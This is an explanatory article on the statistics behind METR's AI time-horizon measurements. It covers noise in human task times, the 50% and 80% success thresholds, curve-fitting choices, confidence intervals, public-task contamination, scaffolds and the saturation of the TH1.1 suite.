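In METR's March 2026 note, Barry made the most detailed estimate of these errors. He assumed that each task has a true length and that the time taken by each successful attempt equals that length multiplied by a random factor. Tasks with several successful attempts show how much the factor varies. He also compared METR's initial estimates with the baselines it later obtained for the same tasks.

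He found that about 80 percent of single attempts take a time within a factor of three of the task's true length. A task with a true length of two hours would usually produce times between 40 minutes and six hours. The average of two successful attempts should be within a factor of about two of the true length 80 percent of the time, and the average of four within a factor of about 1.65.

The estimates are less accurate, with 80 percent of them within a factor of four. Barry recalls in a forum comment being told that only 60 percent of the estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three, while the spread in his own analysis implies about 70 percent. He could check estimates only for tasks that someone later completed under test conditions, and METR may find it harder to estimate tasks that nobody completed.

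The analysis can't detect errors that all baseliners share. If every contractor takes twice as long as an experienced employee, their times will agree and look precise. The analysis also treats each attempt as independent, although the same person often attempted several tasks. Witkin thinks this overlap and the way METR recruited people make it impossible to calculate proper confidence intervals for the baselines.

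### Why the longest tasks are probably overstated

Random errors make some tasks look too long and others too short, but they don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths, because many of those will have been overestimated by chance. Barry therefore thinks that METR's estimates are too high for most of its longest tasks.

A small imaginary suite shows the effect. It has 27 tasks, of which nine truly take two hours, nine take four and nine take eight. Suppose that in each group METR records three tasks at half their true length, three correctly and three at double. Now test a model with a true time horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6:

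| Recorded length | True lengths of these tasks | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Three of 2 hours | 77% |
| 2 hours | Three of 2 hours, three of 4 | 71% |
| 4 hours | Three each of 2, 4 and 8 hours | 64% |
| 8 hours | Three of 4 hours, three of 8 | 57% |
| 16 hours | Three of 8 hours | 50% |

The three tasks recorded at 16 hours actually take eight. The model succeeds on half of them, so the fitted curve gives it a time horizon of about 16 hours, twice the true value. The errors balance in the middle of the scale, since the tasks recorded at four hours have a true geometric mean of four hours. The errors also make the curve about half as steep as it should be, which is why noise tends to lower the 80% time horizon while raising the 50% one.

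METR's suite covers a much wider range of task lengths, so errors of this size distort its curves far less. They should hardly affect a model whose time horizon is well below the length of the longest tasks. Barry found no substantial effect on the 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

### Two attempts to correct for it

Barry first tried capping all task lengths at eight hours, which reduced the time horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. Some reduction was expected, because shorter tasks mean shorter time horizons. Some models still had time horizons above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that the long results don't come from a few wildly overestimated tasks. The cap does not correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task that METR lists at six. It may also shorten some tasks too much, since Barry thinks several really do take eight hours or more.

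His other method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because the noise in the task lengths can't be removed, Barry added more. He created 200 noisier versions of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curves, and measured how quickly the time horizon rose. He then extended the relationship between the noise level and that rate backwards to estimate the rate with no noise.

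For example, if adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies a time horizon by 1.56, the method assumes that the existing noise has already multiplied it by 1.56. Dividing by that factor reduces the time horizon by 36 percent. Barry estimated this reduction for Claude Opus 4.6, which lowered its time horizon from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 38 minutes. He puts the likely reduction for this model at 25 to 40 percent under METR's current method.

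The size of the correction depends on the kind of curve. When Barry gave every model the same slope, noise could no longer flatten Claude Opus 4.6's curve without flattening the others, and the correction was only 6 percent. But that version started with a lower time horizon, and its corrected estimate of 7 hours and 51 minutes was close to the other result.

Barry warns readers not to rely too much on these figures. SIMEX extrapolates a trend beyond the data, and the simulations varied widely. Adding as much noise as he thinks METR's data already contain sometimes had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and sometimes increased it by 150 percent. His earlier model, which calculated time horizons using only tasks with measured times, often gave somewhat higher results than METR's, though mostly within the margin of error. He can't rule out that the right correction for the best models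 is zero, or that it is as large as 60 percent.

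## Why 50 percent, and what the 80 percent figure shows

Even if the task lengths were perfectly accurate, a time horizon would still describe tasks that a model fails half the time, and some critics don't count that as competence. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, many people on social media were alarmed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He stressed in a post on X that a new METR graph showed 50 percent success, "Not 100 or 99 or even 90", and that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI. Epoch AI had already pointed out that the length of task a model can do depends strongly on how often it has to succeed.

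METR's researchers agree with much of this. In his note for METR, Kwa writes that people can't delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon to the model. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

For other work, the value of a 50 percent success rate depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a job takes a person two hours and an AI gets it right half the time. If checking takes ten minutes and the person redoes the failures, the job takes an average of 70 minutes of human time. If checking takes an hour, the average is two hours, so the AI saves no time.

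Like GPT-5, other models commonly solve some tasks every time and others never. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. In 83 percent of these sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for each task, this would happen in only about 60 percent of the sets. This consistency makes models more useful, but only to someone who can tell in advance which tasks a model will solve.

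### Why METR chose 50 percent

METR chose 50 percent because it is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly, as Toby Ord of the University of Oxford explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. The fitted curve is steepest at 50 percent, so an error in the measured success rate changes the time horizon least there. With a slope of 0.6, measuring 55 percent instead of 50 shifts the estimated horizon by about a quarter, while an error of five percentage points at 80 percent shifts it by 40 to 50 percent. Mistaking a success rate of 98 percent for 99 more than doubles the estimate.

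Kwa and colleagues also can't rule out that an AI system able to do month-long tasks, even with a 50 percent success rate, would transform society or cause a catastrophe. This concern fits METR's interest in dangerous capabilities, since an attacker may need only one success.

To see whether the choice of 50% affected the trend, METR also calculated 80% time horizons. These were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% time horizon. On these figures, a stricter standard means models reach a given time horizon later, but the horizon grows at almost the same rate. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, it reaches any given length about 2.3 doublings later, or 16 months at seven months per doubling.

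This is a reply to critics who think reliability isn't improving, but it doesn't help someone who needs reliable work from today's models, for whom a factor of five is a large difference.

### Deriving the 80% time horizon

METR doesn't run a separate test for the 80% time horizon. It reads the number off the same curve, by finding the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80 percent. METR's formula relates the chance of success p to the task length t, the 50% time horizon h and the slope β. Undoing its logistic function gives

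ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

and solving for the task length gives

t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β).

For 80 percent, p/(1 − p) is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 80 percent time horizon is therefore h × 2^(−1.386/β).

With a slope of 0.6, the exponent is −2.31, so the 80% time horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve. In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry corrects for noisy task lengths and gives an 80% time horizon of 76 minutes, 9 percent higher than without the correction. The uncorrected figure must then be about 70 minutes. Since the 50% time horizon is about 12 hours, the slope must be about 0.41. The exponent is then −3.4, so the 80% time horizon is about a tenth of the 50% one. With a slope of 0.6, it would have been 2 hours and 25 minutes.

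### Ord's constant-failure model

Ord proposed a simpler curve, in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h),

so the time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

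One possible reason is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and the agent has to get every one right. If so, agents must be bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In this model, the task length for success rate p is h × ln p/ln 0.5. The 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one, the 90% time horizon about a seventh, and the 99% time horizon about a seventieth. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, Ord's curve and METR's give very different results at high success rates:

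| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 57 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 19 seconds |

Ord combined the model with METR's seven-month doubling time to estimate how far time horizons at higher reliability lag behind the 50% horizon. After the 50% horizon reaches a given length, the 80% horizon should take about one year to reach the same length, the 90% horizon about two years and the 99% horizon about four. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should take another two years.

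Ord thought the constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but called for a proper statistical comparison. The model did not fit METR's human baseliners, whose time horizon was about an hour and a half. It would predict about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI models at correcting their mistakes.

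According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Gus Hamilton later fitted curves that allow the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. The best fits had a falling risk, both for people and, less strongly, for the best AI models. Ord changed his mind and concluded that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It succeeds on about 55 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, that figure would imply a success rate of 9 percent on four-hour tasks. The actual rate is 25 percent, almost entirely from the easier tasks. Someone who saw only the averages would think the agent becomes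 less likely to fail as it goes on. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

Repeated attempts provide some evidence about how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to test whether the risk of failure falls during a task, and found evidence against this for the five leading models in the TH1 data. In TH1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, so it doesn't settle how agents fail.

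### Why the 80% time horizon is not an independent measurement

METR's curve has only two parameters, the time horizon and the slope, which together determine the success rate at every task length. The curve therefore can't be adjusted separately to fit a model's results at the 80 percent level. In his note for METR, Kwa says the 80 percent figure was "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". He warns that a model's 80 percent time horizon can go down when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because success on long tasks flattens the curve.

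This weakens METR's reply about doubling times. If every model had the same slope, the 80% time horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% one, and both would double at the same rate. The close match between the doubling times of 204 and 207 days mostly means that the fitted slopes had no strong trend between 2019 and 2025.

The 50% and 80% trends match less closely for later models. In the first version of the METR paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. From that model to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% time horizon grew less than fivefold. Taken literally, these figures mean that reliability is improving more slowly than overall ability, but part of the difference may come from how METR's curve responds to failures on easy tasks.

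METR fits its curve by maximum likelihood, which makes the fit very sensitive to results that the curve rates as unlikely. If the curve gives a failure a probability of q, that failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln q. For a model with a 12-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives a 0.3 percent chance of failing a one-minute task, so one such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 5.7. A failure on a 12-hour task lowers it by only 0.7. With a slope of 0.41, the predicted chance of failing the one-minute task rises to 2 percent, and a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 3.9. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make a flatter curve the best fit.

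Suppose the model also succeeds on 70 percent of four-hour tasks, and the curve has to match that result. These are the time horizons with each slope:

| Slope | 80% time horizon | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 10.6 hours |
| 0.41 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 16.8 hours |

Failures on one-minute tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80 percent time horizon but raises the 50 percent one and makes the model look better at very long tasks.

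Barry showed that this happens with real data. He altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The change substantially lowered the 50% time horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because it is the model closest to the limit of METR's task suite.

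Critics are right to care about occasional failures on easy tasks, which make a model less reliable. However, METR's curve can't represent a model that is good at long tasks but sometimes fails trivial ones. Those failures instead change the curve's estimate of how success declines with task length, which distorts both the 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons.

### The regularization mistake

Until March 2026, METR's calculation also flattened the curves by mistake. Statisticians often add a penalty to a fitting procedure to prevent extreme results, a technique called regularization. Instead of maximizing only the log-likelihood L, METR's code was maximizing

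C × L − β²,

with C set to 10. The second term rewards small slopes, so every curve came out slightly flatter than the data justified.

The effect on the 50 percent time horizon depended on how capable the model was. The strongest models METR tested succeed on most tasks in the suite, so their curves reach 50 percent at task lengths beyond most of the data. A flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, which raises the time horizon, as in the example above. For a weak model, a flatter curve lowers the time horizon. If a model succeeds on 30 percent of four-minute tasks, its time horizon is 90 seconds with a slope of 0.6 but less than a minute with a slope of 0.41.

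METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026 by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, although their 80% time horizons changed more. The penalty had generally made 80% time horizons too short.

Kwa and colleagues tested different penalty strengths in 2025 and found that they hardly affected the long-run trend. That check was reasonable at the time, but it didn't rule out a larger effect on individual models' estimates as their time horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

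### Other curves

After the correction, Barry tried about a dozen other ways to estimate the time horizon. Some changed the curve's predictions for easy tasks. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so a model always had at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing. Barry based this loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another used a curve that approaches 100 percent much more slowly. Other methods gave less weight to surprising failures when measuring error, or averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length without assuming any formula.

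One of the simplest changes was to give every model the same slope, which limits the effect of a few odd failures and of noise in the task lengths.

Barry gives estimates for several of these methods after his correction for noise, along with the size of each correction. Working backwards gives the approximate results for Claude Opus 4.6 without it:

| Method | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
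|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| METR's curve with a 0.5% minimum failure rate | 11 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change | 11 hours | 68 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes |

Across all his methods, reasonable choices lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100 percent. Most results were still within METR's wide confidence intervals.

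Barry used cross-validation to find out which method predicts best. He removed one family of tasks from a model's results, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. He repeated this for every family and model. The shared slope predicted best on both of his measures of error, though METR's curve and several others predicted almost as well. Barry thinks estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

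Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in an independent analysis. They used 12 measures of accuracy, some of which directly test how well a method estimates the 50% and 80% time horizons. The shared slope beat METR's method on 11 of them.

They then improved on it by letting difficulty rise with task length along a flexible curve, called a spline, that all the AI models share. Their two spline models scored better than the shared slope on all 12 measures. The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which makes it weak evidence about the latest ones.

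Kwa agrees that some kind of spline would be better than METR's curve. He explains in his note for METR that the team wanted a method people could easily understand, and that it has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Speed also matters because METR fits about 300,000 curves to reproduce its results, mostly for the confidence intervals. He recommends a spline to anyone with a large enough benchmark who wants to measure higher success rates. METR had tried splines, but they didn't help. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate one to each model.

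If a shared slope is the better choice, every model's 80% time horizon is its 50% time horizon divided by about five, so the 80% figure adds no information when comparing models. METR's data could still show how reliability declines with task length in general, but not whether one model is unusually reliable for its time horizon.

### Two meanings of 80 percent

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) raised a different problem with the 80% time horizon, which is that "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" is ambiguous. It could refer to success on a task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls "typical", or on a task picked at random from all one-hour tasks, which Moss calls "marginal".

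Suppose a model attempts three one-hour tasks and succeeds in 95 percent of attempts at the easy one, 80 percent at the one of average difficulty and 50 percent at the hard one. Its typical success rate is the 80 percent it achieves on the middle task. Its marginal rate, the mean across all three, is 75 percent, because the hard task lowers the mean more than the easy one raises it. The tasks would have to be shorter for the marginal rate to reach 80 percent. The two rates agree at 50 percent. If the model succeeded in 80, 50 and 20 percent of attempts, for example, both would be 50 percent.

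The size of the gap depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. With that much variation, the marginal 80% time horizon of the best models was about six minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical figure of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was 15 minutes.

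Moss argued that the marginal version is the one that matters in practice, and that METR was reporting something closer to the typical version. If so, METR's 80% time horizons were roughly ten times too long.

In a reply under the post, Kwa disagreed, arguing that METR's result should be closer to the marginal version because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard and unusually easy ones. Kwa added that METR couldn't calculate the typical version because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length.

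Kwa compared three estimates for what he thought was Claude Opus 4.5: Moss's typical estimate of about 110 minutes, METR's estimate of 42 minutes, and Moss's marginal estimate of 5 minutes. Kwa expected a better method to give a marginal estimate above METR's, because it would remove the effect of noise in the human times.

Barry agreed that the marginal version is the right one and had calculated it with his earlier model, which used only tasks with measured human times. His 80% time horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because Moss's model included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. If METR lists a two-hour task at 30 minutes, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard 30-minute task. This makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do, which shortens the marginal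 time horizon.

Moss accepted that the claim about METR's method was wrong, but still doubted that METR's figure was truly marginal, since METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty. Barry replied that he meant only that the figure was closer to marginal than to typical. Moss later updated the post with results for GPT-5.2, an analysis that included METR's older models, and charts of both kinds of success curve. The post's title still says that METR's 80% time horizons are "an order of magnitude off".

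One method in Barry's note for METR provides a rough check. It averages a model's success rates on tasks of similar length, both easy and hard, without assuming that success declines along a particular curve. This comes close to measuring the marginal version directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result was about 67 minutes before any correction for noise, close to METR's 70. Claude Opus 4.6 is a later model than those in Moss's post, but that probably doesn't explain a difference as large as the one between six minutes and 67. The evidence therefore favors METR on this point. But the 80% figure remains uncertain, and Moss thinks any estimate from the public data depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

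### Why METR gives no 99% time horizon

The formula works for any success rate, so METR could easily calculate a 99% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, it would be about 19 seconds. If the slope were 0.6, it would be nearly four minutes, more than ten times as long, so the result depends almost entirely on the slope.

In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring 99 percent reliability properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in total. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on that many would be fairly strong evidence that the model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. A perfect score on 30 tasks would not be. The tasks also have to be varied, or METR could miss the kind that causes trouble in actual use.

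To measure a 99% time horizon, METR would also need the share of faulty tasks to be far below 1 percent, according to Kwa. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible or had broken scoring programs, even a perfect model would succeed only 98 percent of the time, and METR would have to report a 99% time horizon of zero.

METR adds on its results page that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It expects the true time horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50 percent and 80 percent trends are so similar. That may be right, but both trends come from the same two-parameter curves, so their similarity is only weak evidence about the trend at 99 percent.

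## Too few long tasks: error bars, public tasks and the top of the scale

METR would need many more tasks to measure 99% reliability, but it is also short of tasks for the ordinary 50% time horizon. The shortage is worst at the long end of the scale, where the best models' time horizons now fall.

### The 14-task objection

During 2025, the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. Goel points out in *How to game the METR plot* that TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. He worries that investors, researchers and forecasters were drawing large conclusions from so few tasks.

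Goel's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded in roughly 60 percent of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. That suggests a time horizon well above an hour, but METR's estimate was 59 minutes. The model had failed all the tasks of two to four hours, of which there were only six, and this pulled the curve down. Goel thinks most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and he suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models in hacking because of the potential for misuse. If he is right, avoiding that training lowered the estimate of the model's ability on long tasks in general.

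A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from 14 tasks can be. Suppose the tasks are unrelated, all as long as a model's true time horizon, and the model either can or can't do each one. It should solve about seven, but depending on which tasks METR happened to choose, it could easily solve anywhere from four to ten. With a slope of 0.6, solving eight instead of seven would raise the estimated time horizon by about 40 percent, and solving ten would nearly triple it. METR's curve is steadier than this because it also uses results from shorter and longer tasks.

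Goel is also concerned about the subjects of the tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks private, but the HCAST paper describes what each one is about. A company that wanted a longer time horizon could generate similar problems or buy them from a data supplier, then train its model on them. Goel doesn't accuse anyone of doing this. But AI companies have other reasons to train models in machine learning and cybersecurity, and OpenAI has said it does so for its Codex coding models. This training could affect METR's chart in much the same way, since progress on these tasks may not carry over to work that companies care less about. After the discussion of METR's logistic curve, Goel still considered the choice of subjects the more serious problem.

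Kwa disagreed with parts of the post but replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate the time horizon. He then published that list as his note for METR and agreed there that small differences between models mean little.

### What the error bars say about a model

Goel wrote his post just after METR published a time-horizon estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The low end would put the model behind GPT-5, which was already four months old, while the high end would mean it could do most of METR's longest tasks. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because TH1 had too few long tasks to rule out a high value.

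Many people nevertheless treated the new estimate as a sign that progress had sped up. One commenter under *How to game the METR plot* compared the model's success rates with the earlier trend for tasks of each length. Judging by eye, the commenter put the model about one month ahead of the trend on tasks of two to four hours, on trend for tasks of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead for tasks of 8 to 16 hours. The commenter judged it one or two months ahead overall, although its time horizon made it look four and a half months ahead.

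The problem continued with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's time-horizon interval as roughly 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in METR's suite.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, calls such intervals "egregious". It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. It also objects that METR's chart cut off the top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, so readers couldn't see how far ahead of the trend the model might be.

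LawrenceC, who works at METR, accepted that the intervals are large but replied that the differences between models are generally significant. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which tends to shift every model's time horizon in the same direction. A model that solves everything another does, plus a few longer tasks, will therefore still have the longer time horizon. METR calculates each model's interval separately, as Barry's note for METR explains, so the intervals can overlap even when the ranking is clear. To compare two models, METR would have to draw one artificial set of tasks, calculate both time horizons from it, and repeat this to see how often each model has the longer one. LawrenceC thought the best solution was probably to present the uncertainty better.

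This addresses the complaint about GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it helps less when comparing two models released a few months apart. Their results may differ on only a handful of tasks, which another suite might not include.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the intervals to include errors in the human times and the extra uncertainty for tasks that nobody completed. This widened the intervals by 14 percent, a small increase that fits Barry's view that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. Errors that affect all the human times in the same direction would matter more. If the baseliners were consistently slow or fast by as much as individual people typically differ, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

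### More tasks in TH1.1

METR's main practical answer to the shortage was TH1.1, released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though most of them have no measured human completion time.

All of the new tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original study, but they had since passed its quality checks. METR removed 13 other HCAST tasks and two from RE-Bench, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily get a high score without doing the work. It revised another 53 tasks for similar reasons. Half of these revisions changed only the task's definition, and the rest changed its human time, sometimes along with the definition.

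METR then recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. It left out 19 others, some because their developers had withdrawn them, some because they were too old to run in the new software without major changes, and some because they had never been close to the best. The estimates for seven of the 14 show how much they moved:

| Model | TH1, minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
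|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

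These figures are from before METR corrected its regularization mistake in March, and the TH1 intervals differ slightly from those METR first published.

The additional tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. With TH1.1, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. METR still called the intervals "very wide".

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent only because the test changed. If time horizons double every seven months, that increase is equivalent to more than four months of progress. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The ranking stayed the same, as LawrenceC's argument would predict, but the size of the lead depended heavily on the tasks, which supports Kwa's warning about small differences.

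METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. The exception in the table is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate is just below its old interval. But the intervals describe how much an estimate might move with an entirely different set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, although METR revised some of them, so the estimates should have moved less than the intervals allow.

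Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so GPT-5's time horizon went from about 26 times that of the first version of GPT-4 to 61 times. This makes progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rules for deciding which to include. It considers the new suite better overall and thinks the improvement justifies a slight change in what the suite measures.

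### Public tasks

Another possible problem is contamination, which Witkin raises among his objections to METR's chart. If a model saw a test's questions or answers during training, a high score might reflect memory instead of ability.

Barry, in his March 2026 note for METR, counts how many tasks in TH1.1 are public:

| Part of the suite | Public tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 | 66 |
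| HCAST | 28 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 34 | 228 |

About 15 percent of the suite is therefore exposed. When METR published these tasks, it asked people not to train models on them, but it can't enforce the request.

To find out whether the public tasks were inflating the results, Barry recalculated every time horizon with only the private tasks. Most 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, and some models did better without the public tasks. The large exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% time horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse on that measure.

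Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in every attempt at one of the five RE-Bench tasks and in between 0 and 50 percent of its attempts at each of the other four. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of those four and in 86 percent of its attempts at the fourth. On one of those three, which involves a neural network with scrambled embeddings, the success rate rose from 50 to 100 percent.

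When METR asked about the results, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. In simple checks, the model did not seem to have memorized information about the RE-Bench tasks either. Barry's more innocent explanation is that each RE-Bench task involves improving something as much as possible, such as a program's speed, and Claude Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of work in other tests too. He thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon.

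Anthropic's statement is not independent evidence, and simple checks could miss subtler forms of contamination. But Barry's explanation is plausible, and his main point holds even if that explanation is wrong. Five of the 228 tasks account for most of the nearly five-hour difference.

The private-only figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because leaving out the RE-Bench tasks removes about a sixth of the tasks in the range that matters most for this model, possibly including all those with measured human times. When Barry combined the private-only data with his correction for noisy task lengths, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half of METR's published figure. Using the same slope for every model gave a similar result, 5 hours and 36 minutes.

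This check can only detect an advantage on tasks that are already public. Training on similar problems, as Goel described, would raise scores on the private tasks too.

### Scaffolds

A poor scaffold, unlike contamination, would make models look less capable than they are. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally criticized METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It argued that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from these tools. If so, METR's chart had understated the abilities of the best systems since the tools came out in May of that year.

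METR had already done this. In a note of 13 February 2026, METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic reported that time horizons measured with each tool did not differ significantly from those measured with METR's usual scaffolds. After a commenter pointed this out, the critics marked their complaint as a mistake. They had also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 might solve METR's entire suite in Claude Code, and they corrected this by adding that METR had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference.

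The critics still found the result surprising. One commenter said that the choice of scaffold seems to matter a lot on Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, and asked why METR's suite was so robust to it. Nobody in the discussion gave a reason.

With TH1.1, METR also switched the software it used to run its tests, from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and o3's time horizon was 94 minutes there, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. For the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5, the differences in scores were not statistically significant.

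On the new tasks, Vivaria and Inspect gave almost the same time horizons: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. Most of the changes between TH1 and TH1.1 therefore came from the tasks and from chance.

According to its results page, METR now chooses a scaffold for each model based on trials on a small set of practice tasks, with Claude Code and Codex among the options. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model that works best with its developer's own tool. The February result came from particular models, so the effect could be larger for later ones.

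### The 16-hour ceiling

TH1.1 was almost out of date when METR released it. In its progress report for February 2026, METR described the new suite as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could complete most of its tasks. LawrenceC later wrote that Claude Opus 4.6's real time horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately with TH1.1. In May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

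METR needs tasks on both sides of a time horizon to locate it, including some that the model usually fails. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the long ones, METR's curve has to be extended past the data to find where the success rate drops to 50 percent. The result then depends on small differences in success rate and on the slope:

| Success rate on 12-hour tasks | Time horizon with slope 0.6 | Time horizon with slope 0.4 |
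|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 70% | 32 hours | 52 hours |
| 80% | 60 hours | 133 hours |
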